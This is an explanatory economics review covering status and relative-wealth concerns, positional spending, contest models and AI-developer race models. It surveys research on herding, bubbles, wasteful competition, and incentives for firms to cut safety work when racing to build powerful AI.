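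Gollier (2004), in *Misery Loves Company*, finds that under some conditions, people who care about their group's average consumption choose the same portfolios as a group without this concern but with a different aversion to risk. If these conditions fail, people may want lotteries that gain nothing on average, so the group keeps some risks it could have diversified away.

### Competition for scarce local goods

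People may have a reason to keep up with their neighbors even if they care only about their own consumption. Suppose every family spends half its money on land, and the town has a fixed number of plots. If everyone else's wealth doubles, the price of land roughly doubles, and a family whose wealth hasn't changed can afford only half as much land. If the family is averse enough to risk, the higher price makes an extra dollar worth more to it. (With logarithmic utility, the price would make no difference.) The family can protect itself by owning the assets that might make its neighbors rich.

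DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2004) model this kind of competition in *Diversification as a public good*. Borrowing constraints keep the owners of local resources from investing much in financial markets, and investors compete for those resources through their choice of portfolio. Investors may then herd into risky portfolios even if the economy as a whole carries no risk and they could insure against everything. The outcome is Pareto-inefficient because a family that diversifies helps steady local prices, but most of the benefit goes to its neighbors. If some investors are biased or can't diversify, rational investors may take more extreme positions and amplify the effect, as in the example with the employer's shares.

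A similar kind of competition can sustain a bubble. *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2008) models people of the same generation who will later compete for the same investment opportunities, so each fears being poor when the others are rich. They herd into risky securities and drive down the expected return. They are afraid to bet against the crowd even when the bubble will probably burst and cause large losses.

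For this reason, a bet that loses money on average can still be worth taking. Suppose an investment in a new technology returns seven times the stake with probability 1/8 and nothing otherwise, so it loses an eighth of the stake on average. The neighbors have put 20% of their wealth into it. If it succeeds, they will each have 2.2 times their initial wealth, and someone with the utility function above who stayed out will be ruined. That person does best by investing about 16% of their wealth, although they would invest nothing if the neighbors had stayed out. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) presents a model in which overinvestment increases with the risk of the technology and can make its expected return negative.

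Rigoglioso (2007), in an article for Stanford's business school, connects these models with the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and by 2003 the networks had lost more than 90% of their peak value. The episode fits the theory, but so does a simpler explanation, that investors overestimated demand.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that comparison makes bubbles larger. In *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, Haruvy found larger bubbles when traders learned the highest payoff in their market than when they learned the lowest. But prospect theory could also explain this result, as it could the Gothenburg results.

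### Getting ahead

Roussanov's model makes the opposite assumption about the value of an extra dollar. It measures status as the ratio of a person's wealth to the average, rather than as rank. In the one-period version, utility is

*c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) + η*C*^(1 − γ)(*c*/*C*),

where γ measures the aversion to risking consumption and η the weight on status. An extra unit of wealth is worth *c*^(−γ) + η*C*^(−γ), which falls when other people get richer. Investors therefore dislike risks that everyone shares, such as the stock market, and are relatively more willing to hold risks of their own, such as a private business. Unlike the gamblers in Robson's model, they never accept a fair bet, so the business must earn a positive return on average.

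Status is a luxury in this model, so the rich care about it more. Roussanov's preferred values are 14 for γ and 1 for η. With these values, a person in the one-period version with 20% less wealth than average is very cautious, with a relative risk aversion of 13.4. A person with 20% more wealth than average has a relative risk aversion of about 1, the same as with logarithmic utility, but also has a strong additional aversion to shared risk.

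Much of this aversion to shared risk comes from the factor *C*^(1 − γ), which Roussanov includes to keep status and consumption equally important as the economy grows. With γ at 14, a 10% rise in average wealth lowers the status part of an extra dollar's value by 74%. Without the factor, that part would fall by only 9%, so the qualitative prediction would still hold, but the effect would be much weaker.

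### What households own

Roussanov compares the full model with a 2001 survey of American households. Among stockholders, the share of wealth in risky assets was 19% in the poorer half and 63% in the richest 1%. The full model predicts 24% and 98%, while a standard model without status predicts 29% for everyone. The richest 1% held 77% of their equity in undiversified form, such as individual shares and private businesses, and the full model predicts 83%.

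These figures fit a desire to get ahead, but success can also produce a concentrated portfolio. Suppose a founder has half their wealth in a company and half in an index fund. If the company's value grows tenfold and the fund's doesn't change, the founder becomes rich and has 91% of their wealth in the company. Roussanov acknowledges that luck and the difficulty of selling a business may explain some of the pattern. Overconfidence could also explain why people start businesses that pay too little for the risk.

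The evidence that investors try to keep up with their neighbors comes mainly from people who invest close to home. In *Local Does as Local Is*, Ivkovich and Weisbenner (2003) report that the average household in their data held nearly a third of its portfolio in companies based within 250 miles. *Preferences on relative return* (2002) shows that investors who care about their consumption relative to their neighbors' could prefer domestic shares for that reason. But Ivkovich and Weisbenner also found that households earned 3.7 percentage points more per year on their local holdings than on their other holdings, which suggests that they knew something useful about local companies. Seasholes and Zhu (2010), in *Individual Investors and Local Bias*, found no such advantage.

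People may invest locally because they think they have an information advantage, even when they don't. *Portfolio Diversification and City Agglomeration* found that urban investors diversified less than rural ones, and that a perceived information advantage explained this better than social competition did.

Social ties also affect what investors buy. Massa and Simonov (2011), in *Is College a Focal Point of Investor Life?*, found that college ties influenced investors' styles and the shares they chose. But copying doesn't always increase risk. *Good peers, good apples?* studied investors who joined a brokerage on a friend's recommendation. Their portfolios overlapped considerably with the friend's but were better diversified than the average investor's.

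### Learning from a friend or keeping up with one

People may copy a friend's investment because they think the friend has chosen well or because they want to own what the friend owns. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) separated these motives in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*. A Brazilian brokerage called 150 pairs of friends or relatives and offered them a new investment with a minimum stake of about half the median investor's monthly income. A lottery determined whether a client who wanted the investment could have it, so some clients learned that their friend had wanted it but couldn't get it.

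Among clients whose friend had wanted the investment, 42% chose to buy it when the broker said nothing about the friend. The share rose to 71% when they heard that the friend had wanted it but lost the lottery, and to 93% when they heard that the friend had got it.

Comparing the 71% and 93% rates is close to a direct test of whether people want to keep up or get ahead, because a client who wanted to get ahead should have found the investment more attractive when the friend couldn't have it. In a later survey, 60% of those who chose to buy after hearing that the friend had the investment said that wanting to earn the same return was a significant factor. But 44% said that being able to discuss it with the friend was a significant factor, which has nothing to do with relative wealth. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the rise from 71% to 93% was only just significant at the 5% level,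 so its size is very uncertain.

Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele (2014), in *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets*, tested whether it matters which peers people pay attention to. Their 198 participants traded shares in an ice-cream company, which paid only in hot weather, and a glove company, which paid only in cold weather. Holding equal numbers of both removed all risk. By the last round, traders who could see their peers' portfolios carried 36% less risk than those who couldn't. Risk also stayed low when the experimenters gave a symbolic star to the lowest earner in each group, but the reduction disappeared when they gave it to the highest earner.

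Traders' fear of falling behind doesn't have to produce a bubble. Baghestanian and colleagues show that if traders dislike earning less than others, both cautious and risky markets can be stable, because each trader wants to stay near the rest. The evidence is tentative, since each version of the experiment had only five markets. A test using one average per market found no significant difference among the four versions overall, but it did find one between the version without peer information and the version with a star for the lowest earner.

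### Managers who follow an index

Fund managers face both kinds of incentive. Suppose a manager loses their job after finishing more than 5 percentage points behind a stock index, and the index beats cash by 6 points on average with a standard deviation of 15. A manager who holds only cash loses the job 53% of the time. A manager whose returns match the index on average, but differ from it with a standard deviation of 10 points, loses it 31% of the time. Reducing that standard deviation to 2 points cuts the risk to 0.6%. It also cuts the chance of beating the index by more than 5 points from 31% to 0.6%, so a manager who cared mainly about a bonus for doing that would choose the larger standard deviation.

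The balance between these incentives seems to change over a career. Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after performing poorly. The younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less risk unrelated to the market.

### Avoiding last place and reaching first

In *Investment and Concern for Relative Position*, Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite apply their ideas about marriage to how people divide their wealth between an investment whose return is the same for everyone and one whose return is independent for each person. Competition for partners can push people toward the investment with the common return or away from it, depending on the conditions.

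An example shows how the rewards can matter. Ten men start with 1 each, and nine put everything into the same investment, which is equally likely to turn each man's 1 into 1.5 or 0.5. The table gives the tenth man's chance of success under two reward rules, with ties settled at random.

| Tenth man's choice | Everyone but the last marries | Only the first wins a prize |
|---|---|---|
| The shared investment | 90% | 10% |
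| A separate investment with the same odds | 70% | 30% |
| Cash | 50% | 50% |

People have reason to copy each other when there is a penalty for coming last. A prize for coming first favors choosing differently, even if that means taking no risk. When everyone else takes the same gamble, a man can compete for first place by holding cash, because that is the choice most different from theirs.

Whether people should take the same risks as others also depends on their current position. In Robson's model, when everyone else becomes slightly richer, someone above the peak of the wealth distribution has more people close to them in wealth. An extra dollar then changes their rank more, so they should share the risks others take. Similarly, a leading sailor copies a rival, and the richer of two investors moves toward the other's stake. Someone below the peak should prefer separate risks, because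 an extra dollar changes their rank less when others become richer.

Roussanov's model predicts nearly the reverse, because the richest people in it are the most averse to shared risk. Someone near the top of a ranking has few places to gain and many to lose, but the ratio of their wealth to the average can rise without limit. Roussanov reports that concern for rank can also produce a desire to get ahead under some conditions. The concentrated portfolios of the richest households fit a concern for the ratio better than a concern for rank, unless most of those households became rich because a single business succeeded.

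## Competition for position and its collective waste

Besides changing their investments, people who want to rise in rank can work longer hours, buy a bigger house or pay for more tutoring than their neighbors do. If everyone does this to the same extent, nobody moves up, and the extra time and money may bring little benefit.

A positional externality is the loss that one person's rise in rank imposes on the people overtaken. Xiao (2024) quotes the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional good": "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." Suppose ten people, with no ties in rank, each count how many of the others they outrank. The counts run from 9 down to 0 and add up to 45, one for each possible pair. Someone who moves up three places gains 3, and the three people overtaken lose 1 each, so the total stays at 45 however hard everyone tries.

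The inefficient gambling described earlier redistributes wealth without using any up, but competing through effort or spending uses up resources, so it can be wasteful even if everyone is risk-neutral.

### How much of a prize competitors spend

Suppose *n* people compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, as in a raffle. Someone who spends *x* while the others spend *S* in total can expect to gain

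*Vx*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

It pays to spend more until another unit of spending adds only one unit to expected winnings, which happens when

*VS*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1.

If everyone spends the same amount, *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*. Each person then spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

| Competitors | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's average gain |
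|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

If the ten competitors had each spent 0.9 instead of 9, they would have had the same chances and kept 81 more in total. But nobody can achieve this alone, because anyone who cuts only their own spending loses most of their chance of winning to the others.

Actual spending often differs from the formula. Dickson et al. note that competitors for real prizes, such as government favors, seem to spend little compared with what is at stake, while people in experiments often spend too much. They show that diminishing marginal utility can explain both, because it makes people compete relatively hard for small prizes and less hard for large ones.

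Evolution can push competitors to spend more than is in their own interest. Leininger's *Is it really Overdissipation?* contrasts the ordinary equilibrium, in which a finite number of players never together spend as much as the prize is worth, with evolutionary stability, under which they can. Suppose one of the ten competitors spends 10 instead of 9. That competitor's average gain falls from 1 to 0.99, but each rival's falls further, to 0.89. If selection favors whoever does better than the rest, as in Schaffer's finite populations, spending rises until everyone spends 10 and the total equals the value of the prize.

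In nature, competition for mates can favor wasteful traits in males, such as the great size of male elephant seals. If every male were a third smaller, mostly the same males would probably win harems, and all of them would need less food. But a male smaller than his rivals would lose to them, so selection keeps males large. This harms mainly the males, since a few of them can father all the pups. Some traits that help males compete may be less wasteful, for example if they also help females choose healthy mates.

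### When the effort is useful

The formula gives total spending, which is all waste only if the effort benefits nobody else. In Lazear and Rosen's tournaments, the workers' effort produces output for the firm. Spending may also be a payment to someone else, as in the market for status described earlier. But the loss can exceed the spending if competitors harm outsiders, as AI developers might by cutting safety work to finish first.

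Competition for research grants can mix useful and wasted effort. Funders want the research, and the proposals only help them choose it, as Gross and Bergstrom (2019) point out in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. In their model, the effort that researchers waste on proposals can be comparable to the total scientific value of the funded research. Writing a proposal may improve a project, but the researchers could have spent most of that time doing science.

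### Houses and vacations

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) argues that this kind of competition distorts how societies spend their money. Frank asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Frank reports that most people pick the smaller house, but that most would rather have four weeks of vacation where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Frank therefore calls housing a positional good and vacation time a nonpositional one, and concludes that people have too much housing and too little leisure.

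The distortion arises because people compare some goods more than others. Suppose everyone divides 100 units of time between leisure, *l*, and working for a house of size *h*. Their utility is

ln *h* + ln *l* + ln(*h*/*H*),

where *H* is the average house size. Each person does best by putting two-thirds of their time into the house, but since everyone does so, nobody's house is larger than average. They would be equally happy with only 94 units of time if they all divided it evenly. If people also compared leisure, and just as strongly, they would choose an even split without any agreement.

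Frank offers an evolutionary reason for such comparisons. Even in severe famines there was always some food, and it went to those who had more than their neighbors. High-ranking men also took several wives. The argument depends on these examples because selection on relative fitness doesn't by itself produce a taste for rank.

### Spending more to stay in the same place

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models people with different incomes who care about their rank in the consumption of one visible good. In equilibrium, everyone spends more on it than is efficient. Richer people still spend more than poorer ones, so the extra spending doesn't change anyone's rank.

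In a simplified version, incomes are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the visible good is useless in itself, and utility is consumption of other goods multiplied by 1 plus rank. In equilibrium, the poorest person spends nothing on the visible good, the person in the middle spends 0.42 out of 1.5, and the richest spends 0.75 out of 2. If people could see each other's incomes, they would have the same ranks without buying the good, and the middle person's utility would be 2.25 instead of 1.63.

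Hopkins and Kornienko find that in a richer society almost everyone spends more on the visible good, and a person with any given income is worse off. In an earlier version of the paper (2002), they also report that in a more equal society people with low incomes spend more on the good and are worse off, much as in their contest model.

Frank expects the opposite effect from inequality. When the richest build larger houses, people just below them want larger houses too, and so on down the income scale. He points out that the median new house in the United States grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth that standard theories predict. Cheaper mortgages or changing tastes could also have contributed.

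Concern for rank alone can't easily produce this cascade. In the simplified model, a person spends just enough to stop poorer people from copying them, so the spending of the rich doesn't affect the middle. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, notes that models of this type conflict with evidence that the spending of the rich affects everyone else's. Hopkins instead assumes that people care how far behind others they are, not just how many are ahead. Greater inequality can then make many people spend more. If the evidence is right, the usual definition of status as rank leaves out something important.

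### Surveys and lottery winners

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health a choice between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% of respondents preferred the first world, where they would earn half as much as in the second but more than everyone else.

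Nobody had to give up any money to answer this way, and one school of public health is a narrow sample. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that such surveys are misleading and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. Migration seems to support this view, since many people move to richer countries where they will rank lower. But migrants may still compare themselves with the people they left behind.

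Lotteries provide better evidence, because chance determines whose neighbors become richer. Each week, the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postal code and gives cash and a new BMW to everyone there who bought a ticket. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) found that nonparticipants who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than other nonparticipants did.

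Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2018), in *Peers' Income and Financial Distress*, found more serious effects in a Canadian province. They compared large lottery wins with small ones in postal codes with a median of 13 households. A win equal to the median annual income, about C$29,000, raised bankruptcies among the winner's neighbors by 6.6% over the next three years, or about one extra bankruptcy for every 33 wins of that size.

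The bankrupt neighbors' assets suggest that they were comparing themselves with the winners. After larger wins nearby, these people had more valuable houses and cars, but not more valuable furniture, which neighbors rarely see. They also held more in risky securities, so they may have been gambling to catch up as well as spending. These figures cover only people who went bankrupt and don't show how the typical neighbor behaved.

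Estimates for whole countries are less certain. Ferrer, Gonzalez and Nesterova (2025), in *Conspicuous Consumption and Visible Inequality*, estimate that American household spending from 2010 to 2018 could have been up to 25% lower without such comparisons. Where spending on clothes, cars, restaurants and personal care was more unequal within an age group, households spent more on these things, spent less on others and saved less. Ferrer and colleagues found no comparable effect before the 2008 financial crisis, and suggest that social media and low interest rates may explain the change. If the effect is that recent, an inherited taste for status can't explain it alone.

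### Tutoring and tennis

Parents may compete through their children. South Korea combines heavy spending on education with the world's lowest fertility rate. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) models parents who care how their children's education compares with other children's. Each family's spending on tutoring pushes others to spend more, which makes children more expensive. The paper estimates that fertility would be 28% higher without this effect, though the figure depends on the model. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) extend the argument to other countries. In this case, a concern for status reduces the number of offspring, whereas selection would have favored it for increasing that number.

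Winner-take-all careers can attract too many people for a similar reason. A new tennis player who wins a tournament mostly takes the prize from someone almost as good, so the audience gains only a slightly better champion. People may therefore keep entering until the average entrant gains nothing, as in Wärneryd's model.

In professional tennis, 1% of competitors earn almost half the prize money. Grove, Jetter and Papps (2018), in *Career Lotto*, followed more than 13,000 young players from age 13 to 30, estimated each teenager's likely future prize money from their ranking, and looked at who stayed in the sport. Players were more likely to continue when their prospects included a small chance of very high earnings, even after allowing for the average and variance of their likely earnings. Without this skewness, boys would be 23% less likely to continue and girls 5%.

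The economists Sherwin Rosen and Allen Sanderson doubted that such careers attract many reckless dreamers, because people can judge from regular results when to quit. Young tennis players get results every week and are still drawn to long shots, which is good evidence that feedback doesn't remove the attraction. But some of these players may be making a sensible choice, since someone who can quit after a few bad years loses less by trying.

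### Taxes, caps and flatter prizes

Robson's idea of taxing people for the rank they take from others also applies to spending. In the example with houses and leisure, a 100% tax on housing would lead everyone to divide their time evenly if the government returned the money in equal shares. Frank favors a progressive tax on consumption and compares such remedies to charging factories for pollution. Kim, Tertilt and Yum find that a 22% tax on education, together with moderate payments to parents, would be best for the current generation in Korea.

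The right tax depends on how people compete. A consumption tax encourages saving, which helps if people are trying to outspend one another. But families in Cole and colleagues' marriage model compete by saving for their sons, so the tax could make them save even more. The best policy also depends on which comparisons matter to people. Hopkins finds that if people dislike being behind but don't enjoy being ahead, the best policy makes the rich worse off, because they harm others without suffering that harm themselves. If people do enjoy being ahead, the best policy can benefit everyone.

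Competitors could also agree to limit their spending. Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that when all candidates spend more, their chances of success stay the same. If the ten competitors in the earlier contest each had a limit of 1, they would spend 10 in total instead of 90. Real competitors are rarely equal, though, and a limit can protect whoever starts ahead or push people to compete in ways it doesn't cover.

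Flatter prizes reduce the incentive to compete. If the winner of the ten-person contest received 55 and the others 5 each, the prizes would still total 100, but people would compete for a difference of only 50 and together spend 45. Hopkins and Kornienko show that more equal rewards can, under some conditions, benefit everyone, including those at the top. But flatter prizes may also reduce useful effort.

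Funders can replace part of the competition with chance when the effort spent competing has little use. Gross and Bergstrom compare ordinary grant competitions with partial lotteries. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports that drawing lots before review was also associated with lower estimated costs in a German funding program.

### Many ladders and new products

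Some critics doubt that competition for status is a serious problem. *Polycentric status contests* describes how people can choose where to compete. If one person cares most about chess and another about gardening, each can rank first in the contest that matters to them. The ranks in each contest still add up to a fixed total, but people can be more satisfied with them overall. This works less well when everyone needs the same scarce thing, because people can't avoid that competition by choosing a different contest. Frank answers the charge that the theory rests on envy by arguing that a family has to keep up with local spending on housing or send its children to worse schools.

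Critics also argue that luxury spending funds innovation, because rich buyers pay for early versions of products that later become cheap. If so, a tax on such spending would slow innovation, an effect that the simple models leave out. The size of this effect depends on what people buy to get ahead. Early buyers of a new kind of car may help make it affordable for others, but a bid for a house near a good school doesn't create another place at the school.

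## What winner-take-all competition would favor among AI developers and agents

AI developers that cut safety work to finish ahead of their rivals may endanger everyone else, whereas people who overspend to get ahead mostly waste their own money. Competition may lead developers to choose risks deliberately because they expect a large reward for being first, and nearly all the formal models describe this kind of choice. Investors and customers may also favor developers that took risks and happened to succeed, which would make risk-taking more common even if nobody chose it for strategic reasons.

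### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

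Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams have the same safety level *s* and one of them lowers its own by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *e* more than losing if the AI is safe, so the team gains *esε*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and a disaster is now more likely in those cases, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

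*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcut causes a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
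| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team takes more risks when it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If *µ* is 10 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

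In this model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let chance affect who wins and find that races are usually safer when a small lead matters less. Information about rivals can then reduce the danger, because competitors who learn that their capabilities are far apart compete less. Making everyone's capability public is the most dangerous arrangement only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

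### More firms and a bigger prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that stayed out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win.

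Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons AI developers race. Each wants to win the prize, and each ignores the danger to its rivals. In Gan's main scenario, three developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If they agreed on the pace best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4%. Removing the competition for the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap between these two probabilities. Removing it second would close less of the gap, and the average over both orders is 65%.

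Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the modelled developers' responsiveness to the prize just high enough to make them race that fast. These numbers are therefore not estimates of the real danger. Impatience and the ignored danger account for only about a tenth of what it takes to make developers race at that speed, so the prize has to account for the rest. If real developers race partly because they are overconfident, the model would wrongly count that part as an effect of the prize.

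Gan also finds that one developer slowing down achieves much less than a rule for all developers, because its rivals slow down only partly. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement doesn't slow the race, though the audits could still make it safer.

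### Losses that everyone shares

A gambler who loses a private bet falls behind the others. A disaster that destroys every competitor puts nobody behind, so a reward that depends only on rank gives no reason to avoid causing one. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows what this can do to the timing of a race. Suppose the first developer to deploy AGI pays a cost *I* and gets a prize *V* if the AI is safe, which has probability *π*. A disaster costs each developer *D*, and the follower never gets a prize. The average payoffs are

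leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is better. If *π* is 0.8 and *I* is 10, leading is better whenever the prize is above 12.5, whether the loss is 1,000 or 1,000,000. If the loss were 1,000 and fell only on the leader, the prize would have to be above 262.5.

A developer that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's has a further reason to go first. Both developers could think this, though at least one would be wrong. The reason gets stronger as the size of the disaster, *D*, increases. If *D* is 1,000 and a developer thinks its AI is one percentage point more likely to be safe, going first is worth an extra 10, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment.

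The harm from a disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes somebody will deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players who can each race or pause, and the size of the winner's advantage can vary. In a simplified example, racing brings a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both players with 0, and a player who races always beats one who pauses. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. The table shows a player's average payoff.

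| Choices | Winner's advantage of 0.2 | Winner's advantage of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Both race | 0.77 | 0.51 |

If the rival races, the danger is 15% whether or not a player races too, and racing is better in both columns. If the rival pauses, racing creates the danger. With the small advantage, the danger isn't worth it, so two players who have both paused have no reason to start racing. With the large advantage, each player races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused.

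Pausing is more attractive if each racer adds a separate danger. With the small advantage and a 40% chance of disaster from each racer, a player whose rival races gets 0.48 by pausing and 0.32 by racing, so pausing is better whatever the rival does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* similarly argues that mutual pausing can be the only stable outcome if disaster is likely enough. The developers may still disagree about how likely disaster is.

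Restraint can also break down partway through a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms advancing their AI while safety research improves at a steady rate. When the firms are level with each other, they pause if their AI is only moderately ahead of safety research, but race if it is further ahead.

Tan suggests making developers pay for the damage they cause, or having the winner share the prize. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize in the example above, leading is better only if the prize is above 25. If they share it equally, no prize is large enough to make leading better. Liability has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth 10 can take a risk with a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of causing damage of 100. On average the company gains 0.8, since it can lose only its own 10, while society loses 8.2. Insurance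 or government checks before deployment could help, but a fine after a global catastrophe would come too late.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple race by recruiting participants online and pairing them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

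The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race, with probability

maximum risk × fraction of rounds in which they chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser of a race faced no risk.

The table shows the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round, against a rival who does the same.

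| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher levels, the better of these two plans is whichever one the rival chooses, as with the small winner's advantage above.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared 98 people at the 10% level, 105 at 60% and 138 at 90%. From the second round on, these groups chose Unsafe an average of 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, would predict how people played. The data supported neither prediction.

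People did choose Unsafe significantly more often at 10% than at the higher levels. But the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% level. The difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players may have been responding sensibly to a faster rival, or retaliating.

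The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (barely significant, *p* = 0.048). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, and across all situations leaders were no less likely to choose Unsafe than players who were behind. One reason may be that choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so players who favor it tend to lead. The regressions partly control for this by including each player's first move. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, so a new experiment should test the results before anyone relies on them.

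To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy more successful strategies. Some players always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and others start with one of the two and then copy their rival's previous move. When selection is strong, the most common strategy is to always choose Unsafe at the 10% level, to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival at 60%, and to start with Safe and then copy the rival at 90%.

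A strategy of always choosing Safe never lasts, because a rival can choose Unsafe once and stay half a step ahead. Even at the 90% level, choosing Unsafe once in a nine-round race carries a risk of only 10%. The copier that starts with Safe does well at that level because it stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival and so avoids the setback.

The model fits the data best when copying is very noisy, so that a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 units more. It then reproduces the main pattern, with more Unsafe choices at 10% and little difference between 60% and 90%. This match is not independent evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people played and adjusted the noise to fit the results.

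The game also leaves out much of what makes an AI race dangerous. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so falling behind protects people, which it wouldn't do in a shared disaster. Each player has one rival, competes for £2 and can't harm outsiders. Real developers also have reputations, regulators and years to respond to one another. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind and not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

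### How steep is the prize?

These arguments depend on how much better it is to come first than second. Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, because the first AGI would give its owner overwhelming economic and military power. This assumption is a forecast, since nobody has yet observed such an advantage.

The AI market currently has many competitors. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested models from nine companies. But one company could still earn most of the profits. To judge how unequal the rewards are, we would need to know how the companies divide revenue and profit, how long a lead lasts, and how much a company loses when a rival overtakes it.

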